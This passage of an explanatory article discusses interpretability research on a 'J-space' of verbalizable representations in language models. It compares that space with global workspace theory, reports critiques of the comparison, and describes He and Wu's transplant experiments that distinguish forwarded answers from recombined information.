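No special group of neurons carries this medium. Any MLP block or attention head can add to the directions or respond to them, though some of the model's weights favour them. In the middle layers, the next MLP block amplified the word directions up to about ten times as much as random directions, but it did not amplify the writing vectors of single neurons in this way. Gurnee and colleagues also identified the 1 percent of middle-layer attention heads that best copied word directions between tokens. Ablating these heads left 67 percent of the J-space's top 25 words in place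 in the most affected layers, compared with 86 percent after ablating random heads. It changed the most likely next token at only 5 percent of positions, compared with 2 percent for random heads, so even the heads that specialise in relaying J-space content are not a bottleneck for everything the model does.

### The brain's workspace

The name "global workspace" comes from a theory of consciousness that the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed in the 1980s. In this theory, many specialised processes run in the brain at once, mostly without our awareness. A small selection of information enters a workspace, which makes it available to all these processes for speech, reasoning and planning. The theory differs from the hub-and-spoke account of semantic memory, in which damage to the hub destroys knowledge.

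In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache see several parallels between their global workspace theory and the J-space. A model can report what is in the J-space, can hold only a few things there at a time, and can use the same content for many purposes. But their theory predicts dedicated neurons with long connections, concentrated in areas such as the prefrontal cortex, whereas they describe the J-space as "distributed over otherwise standard neurons". The brain also keeps information active through loops of connections, while a transformer's layers run only once per token, although later tokens can build on earlier ones.

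Two of their objections led to new experiments. The first was that information should enter a workspace all at once or not at all, and nobody had shown this for the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues therefore blended the input vectors of two country names in varying proportions. In early layers, the representation changed gradually with the proportions. From about 38 percent of the way through the model, where the J-space begins to have recognisable content, the representation switched sharply from one country to the other.

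The other objection was that 25 active concepts seemed too many, since most estimates for human working memory are three or four. In new tests with lists of unrelated words, only about six of the words were present in the J-space at any comma, and only one or two in any single layer. When the words belonged to one category, such as animals, nearly the whole category was present, including words the model had not yet read. Many of the 25 directions may therefore represent aspects of one idea. Dehaene and Naccache accept that these results suggest a limited capacity, but say it is unclear whether the limits resemble those of the human workspace.

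They also describe an experiment on passages that imply a concept without naming it, such as one about croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower. When the researchers ablated the concept's direction in the early part of the J-space's range, the model could still name the concept, but it failed about five times as often when it had to name something else instead. Ablating the direction in later layers made the model less likely to name the concept at all. If France behaves like the average concept in this test, its direction in the early layers isn't necessary even for saying "France".

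Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long, in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, question whether the J-space is one thing. They think there is strong evidence that a model can report and reason with some of its representations in ways it can't with others, but they want more evidence that these representations form a unified stream, for example by interacting with the same mechanisms. A true workspace would also have to connect specialised modules. If the representations share a property but no mechanism, it would be wrong to call even the medium a "hub".

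Butlin and colleagues add that a vocabulary of tokens is a poor list of concepts. "Dog", "DOG" and "chien" may each have their own direction, while "sheepdog" may have none. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge this problem, which might explain some of their failed swaps, and have started to derive directions for longer words and phrases. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind has replicated some of their findings on an open-weight model.

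### Forwarding an answer or using a message

If parts of a model communicate through a shared channel, the messages could contain either finished answers or information that the receiving part combines with its own knowledge. He and Wu (2026) point out in *Does the Workspace Do the Work?* that the usual experiments can't show which they contain.

Suppose a network has two modules, a source that stores who holds each object and a receiver that stores where each person is. Someone asks, "Where is the football?" Jeff holds it and is in the room, so the right answer is "room". The source could send Jeff's name and the receiver could look up his location, which He and Wu call recombination. If the source also had access to the locations, it could send "room" and the receiver would only have to forward it, which they call relay. Either way, the network answers correctly, and it fails if a researcher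 cuts the channel between the modules.

An ordinary transplant doesn't distinguish the two cases either. Suppose the message comes from a second input that is identical except that Bill holds the football. Bill is in the hospital in both inputs. A relay forwards "hospital", and a receiver that gets Bill's name looks him up and also answers "hospital".

The solution is to change Bill's location in the second input as well:

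| | Holder of the football | Bill's location | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original input | Jeff, who is in the room | Hospital | Room |
| Input that supplies the message | Bill | Kitchen | Kitchen |

If the receiver does not use the transplanted message, the output is still "room". If it forwards a finished answer, the output is "kitchen". If it takes Bill's name from the message and looks him up in its own records, the output is "hospital", which is wrong for both inputs.

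He and Wu first checked this test on small networks in which they knew how the modules divided the work. In the relay design, the output depended only on the source's message, so the source had to compute the answer. In the recombination design, the source sent information about the person, and the receiver had to find the location. They trained two networks of each design and tested each on 1,024 questions. All four answered every question correctly and did badly when the channel was off. After the transplant, the relay networks always gave the "kitchen" type of answer, and the recombination networks always gave the "hospital" type.

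The researchers then applied the test to AFGW, a language model with 6.9 million parameters and four modules that can communicate only through a learned workspace. For each token of the answer, the modules go through four rounds. In each round, they compete to write to the workspace, and all of them receive the result. The researchers trained the model only on final answers, without specifying what the modules should send.

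Four trained versions together answered 2,006 of 2,048 questions correctly, but only 488 with the workspace off. Transplanting a single message produced the "hospital" type of answer in 97.2 percent of cases, compared with 0.4 percent without a transplant. Another 1.0 percent of answers were of the "kitchen" type, and 0.7 percent stayed the same.

Two further interventions show how the message works. Before answering, the receiver searches its own records using a query vector. When the researchers kept the transplanted message but restored the original query in the last round, the original output returned in 2,047 of 2,048 cases. When they kept the original message and inserted only the changed query, they reproduced the transplant's output, again in 2,047 cases. The message therefore directs the receiver to Bill's record instead of Jeff's, and the receiver itself supplies the location.

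Training can produce the opposite result in the same architecture. In another pair of models, the source could read both kinds of record. He and Wu scrambled the receiver's records while training one of the two models, so only the source could work out the answer. Both models had intact records at test time. The ordinary transplant in the table used a separate set of 512 questions.

| Result, of 512 questions | Trained with scrambled records | Trained with intact records |
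|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 511 | 512 |
| Right answers with the workspace off | 45 | 121 |
| Ordinary transplant changes the answer as expected | 512 | 512 |
| Three-answer transplant, "kitchen" type | 511 | 0 |
| Three-answer transplant, "hospital" type | 0 | 512 |

Only the last two rows show that one model forwards answers and the other looks them up. Scrambling the records in only a quarter of the training examples made four other models forward most or all of their answers. A diagram of a model's connections therefore can't show which method the model has learned.

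A trained model may also make little use of the channel. In a similar architecture, one module could read all the records, and the output step could read the workspace directly. Two trained versions answered all 2,048 test questions correctly. Zeroing everything the modules received from the workspace left 2,017 answers correct, and transplanting messages from another question changed no answers. Zeroing the workspace at the output step made 405 answers wrong, so the models used the workspace to help produce the output but hardly used it to communicate between modules.

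### When removal misses a channel

The opposite error is to conclude that a model doesn't use a channel because ablating it does no harm. He and Wu added a second route between the two modules that hold the records and set the workspace to zero in half the training examples. They trained two such models and tested each on 512 questions.

| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers without intervention | 364 | 363 |
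| Lost when the workspace is zero | 22 | 6 |
| Lost when it contains messages from another input | 96 | 84 |
| Changed to the "hospital" type by a transplant | 76 | 134 |
| Changed to the "hospital" type by noise of matching size | 3 | 2 |

These models often use the workspace when it contains a message, although the second row suggests that it is almost unnecessary. Zero ablation misses this use because the models had learned to manage without the workspace whenever it was zero. The transplant detects it because it gives the receiver different information instead of none. Zero ablation could also miss a model's use of a redundant copy of a fact about France.

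### From a small model to France

AFGW has about a thousandth as many parameters as Llama 3.1 8B, but size may not be the main obstacle to applying the results more widely. The four main versions were trained on worlds with four people, four objects and four locations. Without further training, the transplant still produced the "hospital" type of answer 95 percent of the time in worlds with eight of each.

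More importantly, He and Wu built the channel, so they knew where it was and that the modules had no other way to communicate. In an ordinary language model, a researcher first has to find the message and the component that uses it. AFGW also gets all its facts from the input. Changing a sentence could change Bill's location from the hospital to the kitchen, but a language model stores the capital of France in its weights, which are the same for every prompt.

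The researchers ran one experiment on an ordinary transformer, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. The model first named the owner of an object, then received a list of people's locker codes and had to give the owner's code. The researchers transplanted the residual stream at the owner's name, in an early layer, from an input with a different owner and different codes. With the transplant, the model gave the new owner's code from the original list in 71 of 128 cases, compared with 12 without it. The test therefore works in a pretrained transformer, though less cleanly than in AFGW. But the researchers knew where the message was, and the codes were again in the prompt, so the experiment can't show how often language models forward or recombine facts they learned in training.

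Transplanting an activation from "The capital of France is" into a question about a currency already tests whether the activation carries a finished answer, in which case the model should say "Paris", or the country's identity, in which case it should say "euro". Asking about the currency of Japan instead of a placeholder would add He and Wu's third outcome, in which the model ignores the activation and should answer "yen". The France-to-China swap already suggests that the J-space carries identities, since a single finished answer couldn't have produced "Beijing", "Chinese" and "Asia".

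An answer of "euro" would still not distinguish a hub from an access point. A further test, equivalent to restoring AFGW's queries, would keep the transplanted activation but fix the outputs of the later MLP blocks at that position to their values from the original prompt about Japan. If the answer returned to "yen", those blocks probably supply the currency, although their outputs for Japan might instead have overridden the transplant. If the answer stayed "euro", the result would be ambiguous, as in the similar test of Obama's neuron, because attention could have carried a label to another position.
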